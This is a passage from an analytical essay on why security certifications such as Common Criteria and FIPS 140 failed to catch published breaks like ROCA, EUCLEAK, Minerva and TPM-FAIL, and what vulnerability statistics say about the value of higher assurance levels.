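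By a rough, unofficial count using ENISA's smartcard points table, the attack scores 21, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Devising the attack scores 5 points for taking more than a month, 5 for needing an expert and 1 for standard equipment. Repeating it on another 2048-bit key in 17 days scores 6 for time, 2 for a proficient attacker and 2 for equipment. If a vendor successfully argued that the attack needed several experts, more than four months of work and specialised equipment, the total would be 28. The table also doesn't account for the attacker never touching the chip, because using no samples scores zero, the same as using fewer than ten.

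### Explanations for the miss

Schubert says the evaluators missed the flaw because it was outside their scope. An evaluator checks whether a vendor has implemented a function securely, not whether the function itself is secure, so the security of Fast Prime "was never part of the evaluation". BSI's report largely supports his explanation, although he was looking at a similar Infineon certificate and wasn't sure it was for the affected chip. If anything, he is too generous to the scheme, because BSI excludes the implementation of encryption algorithms as well as the algorithms themselves.

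The cryptographers Bernstein and Lange (2017) were not satisfied with this kind of answer. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, they asked whether BSI had never made Infineon justify its method or had accepted a flawed justification. They also asked what certification is worth if it doesn't catch such weaknesses. According to them, the journalist Hanno Böck had apparently put questions to BSI without getting a reply. Scope explains how the chip could pass but doesn't make the omission reasonable. An attacker looks for the easiest way to get a key, and a rating for high attack potential is supposed to reflect that.

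Infineon's claim that the mathematics was new is only partly convincing. The company said that Fast Prime went into use around 2010 after thorough reviews, that nobody knew of a weakness, and that the researchers then developed "advanced mathematical methods" to exploit one. Finding the smaller *M* took ingenuity, but Coppersmith's method was 14 years old in 2010, and Bernstein and Lange trace a related method to a 1984 paper by the mathematician Hendrik Lenstra. By 2013 researchers had also used Coppersmith's method to break real keys from Taiwanese identity cards. An evaluator who saw the formula for *p* could have asked how much of *p* a guess of *a* would reveal.

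An evaluator without the formula could have found the pattern in the chip's output. Ten properly generated public keys would all leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, as the chip's keys do, only about once in ten million tries. Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016), in *The Million-Key Question*, discovered the bias by studying over 60 million key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smartcards. They published in August, and several of them took until the following January to turn the bias into an attack. Bias does not necessarily make a key breakable, but a visible pattern in supposedly random keys from a high-security chip is a reason to investigate.

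Nemec and his co-authors blame secrecy, and Bernstein and Lange agree. Common Criteria awards points when an attacker would need confidential design documents, so vendors have an incentive to keep their designs from the public, including the people most likely to spot a mistake. Two pieces of evidence support them. Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a similar method for smartcards in 2006, but theirs starts from a fresh random number each time and does not have the flaw, so a public comparison might have exposed the difference. Bernstein and Lange also rebuilt the attack in a week of part-time work. Starting from the October announcement and the detection tool's source code, they worked out the formula and wrote software 5 to 25 per cent faster than the original.

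The researchers used no confidential documents, so the attack earns zero points under that heading. The argument from secrecy is therefore about how long the flaw survived, not about an inflated score.

The secrecy argument appears to be wrong on one detail, the claim by Nemec and colleagues that Infineon provided the library without source code even for certification. The 2015 BSI report they cite gives object code as the form in which customers receive the library. The laboratory must have had the source code, since evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 requires it. Someone there could probably have read the line that generates the primes, which makes the failure to catch the flaw harder to excuse.

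Reusing earlier evaluation results may have helped the flaw persist. The 2015 evaluation was a recertification that relied on some results from 2012, and the library's manual dated from June 2011. BSI does not identify which results it reused, so it is unclear whether anyone re-examined the library.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, file VAT forms and vote online. The country runs a public directory of citizens' keys, so Nemec and colleagues could test a large random sample. Of 130,152 citizens, 71,417 (55 per cent) had a vulnerable key, as did all 4,414 e-residents in the sample. Keys for the separate mobile-phone identity were unaffected. In total, about 750,000 cards had the flaw, and all their keys were 2048 bits long, a length the attack could break.

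Estonian authorities at first played down the danger to elections. Bernstein and Lange quote their position that large-scale vote fraud was "not conceivable" because of its cost. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) traces the €60 billion cost estimate to an unnamed expert in Estonian state media. The estimate is 750,000 cards multiplied by €80,000 each.

That multiplication overstates both the price per card and the number of cards an attacker would need. The price came from an early version of the attack, and the researchers had since reduced it to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker with his own computers would pay mostly for electricity, which Nemec and colleagues put at $944 per key at worst and half that on average. An attacker could also change an election without forging every vote. At the average price, the electricity for 10,000 keys would cost less than five million dollars. Bernstein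 and Lange thought the true cost was thousands of times lower than the official estimate and guessed that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier, but they offered no evidence of misuse.

CERT-EU reports that the Estonian authorities reassessed the threat and decided to update the certificates on 760,000 cards. Estonia began blocking the old keys on 3 November 2017, two days before Bernstein and Lange published. The vulnerable code was often in memory that a manufacturer cannot rewrite after delivery, but a card can stop using RSA keys it generated itself. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the discoverers' information page, suggested importing keys generated elsewhere or switching to elliptic-curve cryptography, where the discoverers had found no flaw in key generation. EUCLEAK later showed a flaw in how Infineon's libraries sign with elliptic curves, probably including the library affected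 by ROCA. Switching was still an improvement, since EUCLEAK requires the attacker to get hold of the card.

An Austrian memo about the incident could have alerted Estonia to the problem earlier, but it did not. BSI's certification report required Infineon to inform the certification body immediately of any vulnerability, but it listed no duty to inform governments whose citizens carry the chip. Infineon says it immediately informed its customers, but a country that buys finished identity cards from a card maker may not be one of them. In that case, the country's experts depend on someone further up the supply chain to pass on the warning and explain the danger clearly.

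### Certificates after the disclosure

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. On 5 September, during that wait, BSI issued a new certificate for the same M7892 chip, and the title of its report (BSI, 2017) still included RSA library version 1.02.013. Infineon says it developed the corrected function in close cooperation with the German certification body, so BSI probably knew about the flaw by then. Infineon's customers may have known as well, but outsiders could not tell from the title.

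The corrected library followed soon after the disclosure. Infineon's *M7892 B11 Security Target Lite* (2017) was revised on 10 November for a recertification that added version 2.07.003. The 2015 certificate does not seem to have ended early, since sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* gives its normal expiry date in November 2020. Its successor that month covered both the old library and the new one. The BSI (2024) certificate still has 1.02.013 in its title, alongside two later versions.

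There may be a good reason to keep the old version. Infineon also offered a slower key-generation method without the flaw, and the library's encryption and signature functions are safe with keys generated elsewhere. A certificate that never rated RSA key generation can remain formally correct even when key generation is flawed. But a buyer can't tell from the title of a current certificate whether a card makes weak keys. CRoCS recommends generating an RSA key on the device and running the division test on the public key, which is quick and the only reliable check.

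## Other breaks of certified products, sorted by what the evaluation missed

Evaluators missed EUCLEAK and ROCA, both flaws in Infineon's cryptographic library, for different reasons. The laboratory that passed the EUCLEAK chips was supposed to test their signatures against side-channel attacks, but it did not find the leak. BSI left RSA key generation out of the functions it rated on the ROCA chips, so nobody had to attack it. Missing a leak it looked for casts doubt on a laboratory's other results. Buyers have reason to reread the scope of their own certificates when a flaw turns up in something the laboratory never examined.

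### How to classify a break

Three checks, in this order, sort most breaks of certified products:

1. List what the attacker used, including the component, its version and the mode it ran in, and compare the list with the certificate. For FIPS 140, look at the module boundary, the firmware version and the caveat. For Common Criteria, look at the target of evaluation and the manuals that users must follow. If the attacker relied on something the certificate excludes, the break is outside its scope.
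2. If everything matches, look for the requirement that would have made the laboratory test the property that failed. FIPS 140 sets the same requirements for every module of a given type and level. In Common Criteria they are in the security target, and the certification report may add exclusions, as BSI's did in the ROCA case. If no requirement covers the property, the flaw was in scope but untested.
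3. If a requirement does cover it, estimate the effort the attack takes and compare it with the grade. If the attack takes less effort than the grade demands, the laboratory missed it. If it takes more, or depends on a method that nobody had at the time of the evaluation, the attack does not show that the laboratory made a mistake.

A serious attack can therefore leave a certificate intact. Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2015) inserted a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit, into a Kingston USB drive certified at FIPS 140-2 level 2. The drive encrypted data on an FPGA, a chip that takes its circuit design from a file, and they altered that file. Their scenario was an agency that intercepts a delivery and sends on an altered device. Level 2 requires only tamper evidence, which would not stop such an agency.

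Vendors and certification bodies have a reason to stop at the first check, because a break outside the evaluated scope does not invalidate the certificate. Their account is often correct, but it is worth comparing with the researchers' findings.

### Breaks outside the certified scope

The IBM 4758 was a card costing about $4,000 that banks plugged into a computer to guard the keys behind customers' PINs. It was the first device of its kind to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the predecessor of FIPS 140-2, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. A sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounded its circuits. The sheet sat in a chemically similar resin, so anyone who removed the resin would probably damage the conductors. The card had an X-ray sensor, and it erased its keys when it became cold, because memory chips below −20 °C can keep their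 contents for minutes without power. In November 2001, the Cambridge website reported no known successful physical attack on the card.

Clayton and Bond extracted the card's keys through its ordinary commands, as they explain in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* (2003). Banks that shared a top-level key split it into three parts. Three officers each typed one part into the card, which combined them bit by bit with XOR. No officer learned the key, but any of them could flip chosen bits of it by changing his own part. A corrupt officer could therefore create 16,384 keys that differed from one unknown key by known amounts, so finding any one of them would reveal the rest.

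The officer then had the card encrypt a block of zeros under every key in the set, all of them DES keys with only 56 bits. A $995 circuit board tested 33 million keys a second, so it would take about 35 years on average to find one particular key. But the board could compare each guess with 16,384 results at once, which cut the typical wait for a first match to about 25 hours.

The PIN keys used 3DES, a much stronger cipher, and the card would not export them under a key as weak as single DES. But the software allowed 3DES keys with two identical halves, which are no stronger than single DES, and it let the officer combine halves of two such keys into one that looked full-strength. The officer could have the card export the PIN keys under this combined key, then work out the combined key later. The session with the card took 10 minutes, and the two searches that followed took between 5 and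 37 hours each. With a PIN key, a thief could calculate customers' PINs from their account numbers.

The attack needed an insider with physical access and permission to enter key parts, but not an accomplice. IBM fixed the flaw in February 2002 with software that separates the officer who checks a key from those who can change it.

IBM's hardware and firmware had passed at level 4 and its operating system at level 3, but nobody had validated the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the command software that IBM supplied free with the card. The researchers accepted that they had not broken the FIPS validation, but asked what assurance a bank gets from a validation that can leave out the product's commands. The case supports level 4 as a measure of tamper resistance, since the physical defences held, but those defences gave a bank little protection against staff who could use the card's commands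 to extract its keys.

The USB drives that the German security company SySS broke at the end of 2009 were much easier targets. They encrypted files with AES-256, a strong cipher, and a Windows program checked the user's password. Schneier (2010) reports in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* that after any correct password, the program sent the same string of characters to every drive of the type. SySS wrote a small tool that changed the program in memory so that it sent the string whatever the user typed. Anyone with the tool could then read the files "by just a few mouse clicks" (Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber, 2011, *Programmed Insecurity*).

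The certified models included SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition and Verbatim's Corporate Secure FIPS Edition, both at level 2. Reports conflict on whether the affected drives from Kingston, the third maker, were certified. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists them as uncertified, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all the affected drives had level 2 certificates.

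The drive was partly at fault, because it accepted a fixed string as proof that someone had entered the password. FIPS 140 covers how operators log in, so an evaluator who asked what the drive checked before unlocking could have found the flaw by examining the drive. This weakens the case for treating the break as outside the scope of certification, which rests on blaming the software that authorised decryption. NIST blamed that software, not the module it had certified, in its initial analysis, and Verbatim took the same view.

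A similar gap between product and certificate left the Athena IDProtect smartcard vulnerable. In *Minerva*, Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues recovered its private key in about 30 minutes with an ordinary card reader and a laptop. As in the EUCLEAK case, the card produced ECDSA signatures, which depend on a one-time number *k*. Multiplying by *k* ran one loop iteration for each bit of *k*'s length, so the card finished sooner when *k* began with zeros.

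A few leading zeros don't give away *k*, but they limit the private key *d*. Rearranging the signature equation gives

*k* = *s*⁻¹ × *h* + *s*⁻¹ × *r* × *d* mod *N*

where *d* is the only unknown on the right-hand side. If *k* begins with three zero bits, the right-hand side must be smaller than about an eighth of *N*, which rules out most values of *d*. Each fast signature adds another such condition, and a lattice algorithm, which searches for unusually short combinations of long lists of numbers, finds the *d* that meets them all. On average each signature gives about three quarters of a usable bit, so a 256-bit key needs at least 342 signatures. The attack on the card took 2,100 because its timings were noisy.

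By a rough, unofficial count with ENISA's current points table, the attack scores about 13 points, below the minimum of 16 that every AVA_VAN grade requires. Devising the attack scores 3 for taking less than a month, 5 for needing an expert and 1 for standard equipment. Repeating it scores nothing for time, 2 for needing a proficient attacker and 2 for equipment.

The Athena card was certified at EAL4+, according to the Pwnie Awards, annual prizes for security research. Its chip was also FIPS 140-2 validated. The vulnerability came from the card's Atmel library, which had its own Common Criteria certificate from 2009. The library offered both secure and faster signature functions. According to its security target, the faster ones had no side-channel protection and "must not be used for secure data". NXP, which bought Athena in 2015, confirmed to the researchers that Athena had used the faster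 ones.

Neither Common Criteria certificate covered the function that leaked. The library's certificate excluded the fast functions, and the card's certificate, from 2012, left ECDSA out of its security requirements. The laboratory that evaluated the card therefore had no reason to check which signature functions the card used.

A careful buyer could have spotted the gap from the public documents alone. Janovsky and colleagues add that the researchers could match their card to its certificate because the certification report listed the production data stored on the chip. When a report includes this data, a card's owner can make the same check.

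### Covered by the certificate but never tested

Until 2016 NIST approved a random number generator known as X9.31, which encrypts the current time to produce its output. If E means encryption under a fixed key *K*, *T* is the time and *V* is an internal value, the generator computes

*R*₁ = E(E(*T*₁) ⊕ *V*₀) and *V*₁ = E(*R*₁ ⊕ E(*T*₁))

where ⊕ is XOR. *R*₁ is the output, and *V*₁ goes into the next round. Researchers had known since 1998 that the design fails if an attacker learns *K*. Given two outputs in a row, he guesses the two times. Decrypting *R*₂ and removing E(*T*₂) gives one value for *V*₁, and the formula above gives another. When the two agree, he has the generator's internal state and can calculate later outputs by guessing their times.

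*K* therefore had to be secret, but NIST's descriptions of the algorithm did not specify how to create it. In *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018) checked how vendors said they created it in the public security policies that FIPS 140 requires. They found 288 vendors with relevant certificates. Of these, 127 did not describe the key and 149 described a safe way of creating it. The other 12, with 40 product lines in total, described a fixed key, in phrases such as "hard-coded in the module".

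The researchers could obtain only one of these products, version 4 of Fortinet's FortiOS, the operating system of a widely used range of firewalls and VPN gateways. Fortinet's security policy described the key as "generated external to the module". This was accurate, but the key in both copies they examined was the sample value that NIST had published for testing the algorithm.

Someone who had extracted that key from one copy of the software could decrypt VPN traffic from other gateways running it, just by recording the traffic. The devices sent raw generator output unencrypted during the handshake and used the next outputs to make the secret. Finding the generator's internal state took less than a second. In an internet scan, the team recovered the state for more than 23,000 Fortinet devices, but recovered VPN keys from only a handful of machines because many gateways do not respond to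 unknown computers.

The true number of vendors could be higher or lower than twelve. BeCrypt told the researchers that the fixed key in its product was only for self-tests, and Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory, which would make it hard to steal. Cisco agreed with their reading of its document but could no longer find the source code. Some of the 127 silent vendors may also have used fixed keys. Even so, the testing clearly failed, because the generator was inside the validated modules and the laboratories passed documents describing a weakness that experts had known about for years.

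A fault in Yubico's FIPS login tokens came from FIPS 140's own requirement that modules test themselves when they power up. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), these tests left predictable data in the buffer that supplied random numbers. The token's first operations after power-up used this data until it ran out.

For an ECDSA signature, up to 80 of the 256 bits of *k* were then the same every time. Each affected signature could therefore reveal up to 80 bits, compared with less than one on average in the Minerva attack, so about four could contain enough information to reveal the key. An attacker did not need the token, only several signatures that it had made right after power-up, which could come from signed documents and software. Website logins were safer, because the attacker would first have to get inside the encrypted connection. RSA keys made at power-up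 also contained up to 80 predictable bits out of at least 2,048, which Yubico did not consider enough for a practical attack.

NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018) rated the token at level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. It carried a caveat that available entropy, or randomness, affected the strength of the keys, but a buyer could not have guessed the flaw from that. As with the ROCA keys, known-answer tests would not expose the flaw. Yubico itself found the flaw in March 2019, replaced affected tokens and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. NIST revoked the certificate, citing the flaw.

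Yubico's ordinary tokens didn't have the fault, so during this period the certified version was the weaker one. When Yubico published its advisory in June, NIST had revoked the old firmware's validation and the corrected firmware was still being validated, a familiar problem with FIPS patches.

### Tested and missed

Laboratory reports are usually confidential, so it is harder to prove that a laboratory tested for a weakness and missed it. EUCLEAK is the best-documented example. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) describes another probable one, a timing leak in two TPMs (security modules), Intel's firmware version and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. As with the Athena card, signing took less time when the one-time number began with zeros. An attacker could time the signatures without opening anything, using software on the same computer or another machine on the same network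 switch. The original attack needed about 40,000 signatures, and the Minerva team later cut that to 900 on the same data.

A Common Criteria laboratory has to consider side-channel attacks, and timing is the simplest side channel to measure. If the security target covered ECDSA signatures, the leak belongs under this heading. FIPS 140-2 did not require side-channel tests, so under that standard the same leak counts as untested.

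A competent search for one leak can miss another nearby. The Minerva team ran its timing tests on 11 other smartcard models and found no leak, but warned that the tests might not be exhaustive. The 11 included an Infineon SLE78 card and a Feitian A22 model, and Roche later used the same chip family and card line to develop EUCLEAK. The Minerva team had looked for variation in the multiplication by *k*, while Roche found his leak in a different step, with a probe over the chip.

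Taiwan's citizen cards, used for filing taxes and other government services online, fall under two headings because the chip and the finished card had separate certificates. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) downloaded about three million certificates from the public directory and looked for pairs of keys that shared a prime. That should never happen with properly random keys, and finding the shared prime takes only a greatest-common-divisor calculation. The search took 45 minutes on one desktop processor and broke 103 keys.

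One prime, the first above 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰, appeared in 46 of them. A card would produce this prime if its random number generator returned only zeros. Other primes consisted of a short pattern, such as 001, repeated to the end. The team generated more primes of this form, then used Coppersmith's method, the basis of the ROCA attack, to find primes that departed from a pattern in places. It broke 184 keys in total.

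The Japanese company Renesas made the chip, which had a German Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ after tests by the laboratory T-Systems. The team's SmartFacts website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, lists the card built on it as certified to FIPS 140-2 level 2 after tests by the laboratory DOMUS. The card had two modes, and only FIPS mode included a check of the generator for obvious failures and further processing of the output before use. The FIPS certificate was valid only for that mode, but the Taiwanese authority estimated that it had issued about 10,000 cards in the other mode through "human error".

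This break was therefore outside the configuration that the FIPS certificate covered. FIPS mode would have helped, though perhaps not always. The test that FIPS 140-2 required could be as simple as comparing each 16-bit block from the generator with the one before. A generator stuck on zeros fails that test immediately, but one that repeats 001 passes because 16 isn't a multiple of three, so neighbouring blocks always differ.

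The chip's evaluators have less of an excuse, because the generator was part of the chip. SmartFacts concludes that they probably ran basic checks, on a few chips and in a narrow range of conditions, and finds no sign that anyone assessed the generator's design. The certification report required further processing of the generator's output but left this to whoever wrote the card's software, and the certificate stayed valid whether or not they did it. The team did not work out what made the generator stick. Testing a few chips in a laboratory might well never reveal a fault that affected only some cards in the field.

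### Who pays the laboratory

A common explanation for these failures is the conflict of interest that Řezník and Švenda pointed out. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that raises problems delays its own client and may lose the next contract. NIST gave this explanation some support when Cohney and his colleagues asked how the laboratories could have passed documents that described a known weakness. The agency mentioned that vendors pay the laboratories, but it also pointed to the laboratories' workload and the skill of their staff.

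Of these cases, incentives best explain the ones where the vendor left the weak part out of the evaluation. IBM did not submit its command software, and the security requirements for Athena's card did not include ECDSA. Neither laboratory had to be lenient, because the weak part was outside its evaluation. A laboratory working for a bank would probably have started with the commands that bank staff could use.

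It is harder to say why the evaluation missed the fixed generator keys. A laboratory may have noticed them and kept quiet to please its client, or the reviewer may not have known why they mattered. NIST shares the blame because it approved the algorithm without a rule for creating the key. Incentives explain very little about the Taiwanese cards in the wrong mode or the YubiKey fault, after which Yubico had to run a replacement programme and lost a certificate. Having buyers pay the laboratories would not have prevented either problem.

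Secrecy hid flaws more than it caused them. Outsiders found the fixed keys by reading public security policies, and the warning about the fast functions was in a public security target. But outsiders cannot check how T-Systems tested the Renesas generator, and Renesas never published its software for testing the generator or its guidelines for processing the output. Publishing more documents would let other people find what the laboratories overlooked, though it would not make the laboratories stricter.

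One way certification bodies have answered criticism is to point to the certificate's scope, as NIST did with the USB drives and BSI did, in effect, with ROCA. This answer is usually correct, but few buyers understand that a certificate is limited in this way. Schneier blames marketing departments for encouraging customers to equate meeting a standard with security, and the University of Cambridge researchers wanted IBM and the FIPS programme to rethink how vendors used validation in advertising.

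The other answer is reform. NIST told Cohney and colleagues that it was moving to automated testing, that it had introduced the five-year limit on validations in 2016 to clear out old ones, and that an effort was under way to make vendors fully responsible for the security of their products. Automated tests remove some of the laboratory's discretion and much of its workload. They would not have caught the fixed keys, because the generator's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the key, so someone has to read the design to find the flaw. They also can't test software that the vendor never submits. Making vendors responsible would address their incentives more directly, because a vendor held responsible for a break has less to gain from a narrow scope or a lenient laboratory.

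## Estimating from the record how much a higher level is worth

Measuring how often certification fails, and whether a higher level makes failure less likely, requires a count across all certified products, not just the broken ones. Janovsky and colleagues made such a count for Common Criteria in their sec-certs study, and tested whether products with higher levels had fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

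### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

The National Vulnerability Database lists each flaw with the vendors, products and versions it affects. The sec-certs software compared these entries with the titles of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. It accepted a match only if the vendor was identical, the main version number agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found 89 per cent of the matches correct.

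The team found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active certificates and 274 archived ones, about 7 per cent of the total. The true share must be higher, because the software found a database entry of any kind for only 684 certificates, and more than half of those had a vulnerability. The other 87 per cent of certificates cover sound products, but also products that nobody examined or that the database lists under another name.

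About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. For many products, the rules make this unsurprising. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of how evaluations go wrong, explains that vulnerability analysis under the American protection profiles starts with a search of public sources. The laboratory then tests whatever the search suggests, assuming an attacker of basic ability. No step requires the evaluator to find an unknown flaw. The other 41 per cent were public before certification, which looks worse, but some of these products may already have contained the patch, and certification documents rarely list the patches a product includes.

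The flaws were ordinary software mistakes. Buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, were the most common (892), followed by failures to check input (487). Janovsky and colleagues found this mix similar to one that another research team had reported for open-source projects, so certified products do not seem to have a distinctive set of weaknesses. None of the ten most common categories is specifically about physical attack.

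### What rank correlation measures

Assurance levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, since EAL4 is not twice as much as EAL2. The researchers therefore used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It ranks the products by level, ranks them again by their vulnerabilities, and measures how far each product moves between the two rankings. If no two products tie, the formula is

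*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a product's two ranks and *n* is the number of products. The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose five products at levels 1 to 5 have vulnerabilities with severity scores of 9.8, 7.5, 8.1, 5.3 and 6.1. Ranked from mildest to most severe, they are 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2. Subtracting each rank from the product's level gives −4, −1, −1, 3 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 36, so Spearman's *ρ* = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. That would be a strong sign that higher levels go with milder flaws. In the real data many products share a level, so they get the average of their ranks and the arithmetic changes slightly.

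The team measured the number of vulnerabilities that became public while each certificate was valid, and their average CVSS severity score. These are the main results:

| Requirement | What it grades | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL | Overall thoroughness of the evaluation | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN | Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
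| ALC_CMC | How the vendor tracks versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| ATE_COV | Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| ATE_IND | Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| ADV_FSP | Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| ALC_FLR | Procedures for handling flaw reports | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Certification levels are almost unrelated to the number of vulnerabilities. The correlation for EAL could easily be chance. The correlation for AVA_VAN probably isn't, because the sample has about 2,600 products, but the correlation is too weak to help anyone choose between two of them.

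The link with severity is clearer. Janovsky and colleagues call it strong, but moderate would be a better word, since a correlation of −0.34 means that AVA_VAN accounts for roughly 12 per cent of the variation in the severity ranking (−0.34 squared). The correlation also rests on far fewer products, because a product without vulnerabilities has no average severity. The published significance figures imply a sample of about 180 for both EAL and AVA_VAN.

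Better evaluation may well explain some of this pattern, but vulnerability analysis does no better in the table than version tracking, which is mostly good record-keeping. A higher EAL raises many requirements at once, so the data cannot separate the effect of attack testing from that of a well-organised vendor. Product type is another possible cause. The American scheme has dropped EALs and evaluates every product in a category against the same profile, so differences in level are partly differences between categories. CVSS also gives lower scores to flaws that need physical access, even when the attack is easy for someone who has the device.

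In the last row, by contrast, vendors with stricter procedures for handling flaw reports had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, but for the number of vulnerabilities, a test for a positive correlation would put the odds of getting this result by chance below 1 in 100. These vendors probably don't make worse products. They may publish flaws that others fix quietly, in which case the database partly measures openness.

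### Why the chips are missing

These correlations exclude smartcards and smartcard chips, the certified products for which tamper resistance matters most, because the matching found only two vulnerabilities in that category. ROCA was matched to 16 certificates, and a side-channel attack on the NXP chip in Google's Titan login key was matched to the other seven.

The team's own case studies show how much that count misses. A search of the certification documents found 119 more certificates that refer to the 16 ROCA certificates, although a reference does not prove that the product has the flaw. The same kind of search added 15 certificates to the seven for the Titan attack. For the TPM-FAIL timing leak, which affected a security chip outside the smartcard category, the team found six certificates with vulnerable firmware, whereas the researchers who discovered the leak had reported one.

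Even a complete list of smartcard flaws would be hard to correlate with certification level. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97 per cent of certified smartcards are at EAL4 or above, and that smartcards make up 72 per cent of all active certificates in that range. The standard profile for security chips requires AVA_VAN.5, so there are hardly any lower-rated chips to compare them with. Leaving smartcards out of the study therefore removed most of the upper end of the scale, but including them would have meant comparing smartcards with firewalls.

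The matching also treats every part of a product as part of the target of evaluation, so a flaw in a feature that the laboratory never examined counts against the certificate just as much as one the laboratory missed. Janovsky and colleagues defend this by arguing that most buyers assume the certificate covers the whole product. The figures are therefore a fair measure of what buyers get, but they don't show well how thoroughly the laboratories did their work.

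FIPS 140 has no comparable figures. Janovsky (2024), in *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates*, listed the matching of modules to vulnerabilities under "What we're failing at". His example was TPM-FAIL, where the vulnerability database entry and a FIPS certificate name the same chip but different firmware. He asked NIST and vendors to give every module a standard product identifier, which would solve much of the problem. Until somebody matches modules to vulnerabilities, there is no statistical evidence on whether a level 3 module resists attack better than a level 2 one.

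### Which breaks become public

A break enters the public record only if a flaw exists and somebody looks for it, finds it and publishes it. Certification may affect each of these conditions. If certified chips were half as likely to have a flaw that a good team could find, but researchers were three times as likely to examine them, they would have one and a half times as many published breaks as uncertified chips despite being better made.

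Researchers have more reason to attack chips that protect passports and bank accounts, and certification also produces public documents, which uncertified chips lack, that help them find similar chips. The team that attacked the Titan key could not load its own keys onto the chip, so it used German and Dutch certification reports to find ordinary smartcards with similar NXP chips to practise on.

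Other effects hide breaks. Makers of secure elements often sell them only under non-disclosure agreements, which keeps many independent researchers away. Vendors can warn their customers privately, as Infineon did months before ROCA became public. Criminals and intelligence agencies with a working attack have good reason to keep it secret. Flaws that a laboratory finds before certification normally leave no public trace, so the record omits the successes that would best support the case for certification.

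A certificate that ends early may indicate an undisclosed flaw. The sec-certs team found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year. Only two had a known vulnerability, and the team concluded that vendors mostly withdraw certificates for other reasons. But certification bodies don't have to publish the reason, so some of the other 41 could have had undisclosed flaws. *Chain of trust* describes four certificates that the authorities archived together after someone discovered a vulnerability. Vendors then reused those evaluations to get new certificates quickly, and a later electronic passport product still cited the compromised components in its certificate. In other cases, vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certified scope.

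Nobody has measured any of these effects, so the direction of the total bias is unknown. The raw number of published breaks is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### Eighty evaluations and one library

About 80 evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw. This looks like the strongest number against certification, but how much weight it deserves depends on whether the evaluations were separate attempts to find the flaw.

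If each evaluation has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 5 per cent, 80 evaluations would all miss the flaw only 1.7 per cent of the time, so 80 misses would be good evidence that *p* was lower. If *p* were 1 per cent, they would all miss it 45 per cent of the time, so that result would not be surprising. The table repeats the calculation for smaller numbers of separate searches. Its last column gives the highest *p* at which every search would still miss the flaw at least one time in 20.

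| Separate searches | All miss if *p* = 1% | All miss if *p* = 5% | All miss if *p* = 20% | Highest plausible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45% | 1.7% | almost never | 3.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% | 95% |

One laboratory did all the evaluations, and the library was largely unchanged throughout, so it may be more realistic to count four searches, one for each chip family, than 80. Four misses are compatible with a laboratory that finds half of all such flaws. If the laboratory examined the inversion code thoroughly once and then relied on that conclusion, there was only one search, and we can infer almost nothing from one miss about how good the laboratory usually is.

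A shared belief has a similar effect. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that everyone in the field considered the algorithm safe and nobody checked it, and that otherwise each evaluation had a separate 5 per cent chance of finding the leak. The chance of 80 misses is then about 31 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent. More evaluations cannot bring it below 30 per cent, but an evaluator who doubts the shared belief could. This partly excuses the laboratory, but it also makes a long certification history much less reassuring.

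Smartcards share components more than any other type of certified product. According to *Chain of trust* by Janovsky and colleagues, 62 per cent of them relied on another certified product in November 2023, and the ten most widely used components were in 23 per cent of all valid smartcards. Seventy-seven other products relied directly or indirectly on an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, more than on any other component.

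Components with more dependants also tend to have higher EALs (rank correlation 0.23). This makes sense because the most important parts deserve the most scrutiny, but it also means a flaw in a highly rated chip tends to affect more products. The researchers checked 245 references in 14 groups of related products by hand and found that 69 per cent reflected actual use of the component. They excluded the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check.

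Some certification bodies try to limit the risk from outdated evaluations by requiring a component to be reassessed after 18 months. One per cent of Dutch certificates, 19 per cent of French ones and 23 per cent of German ones broke this rule. The French figure fell to 4 per cent for products certified since 2020, but the German one did not improve. These figures may be slightly too high because some reassessments are unpublished.

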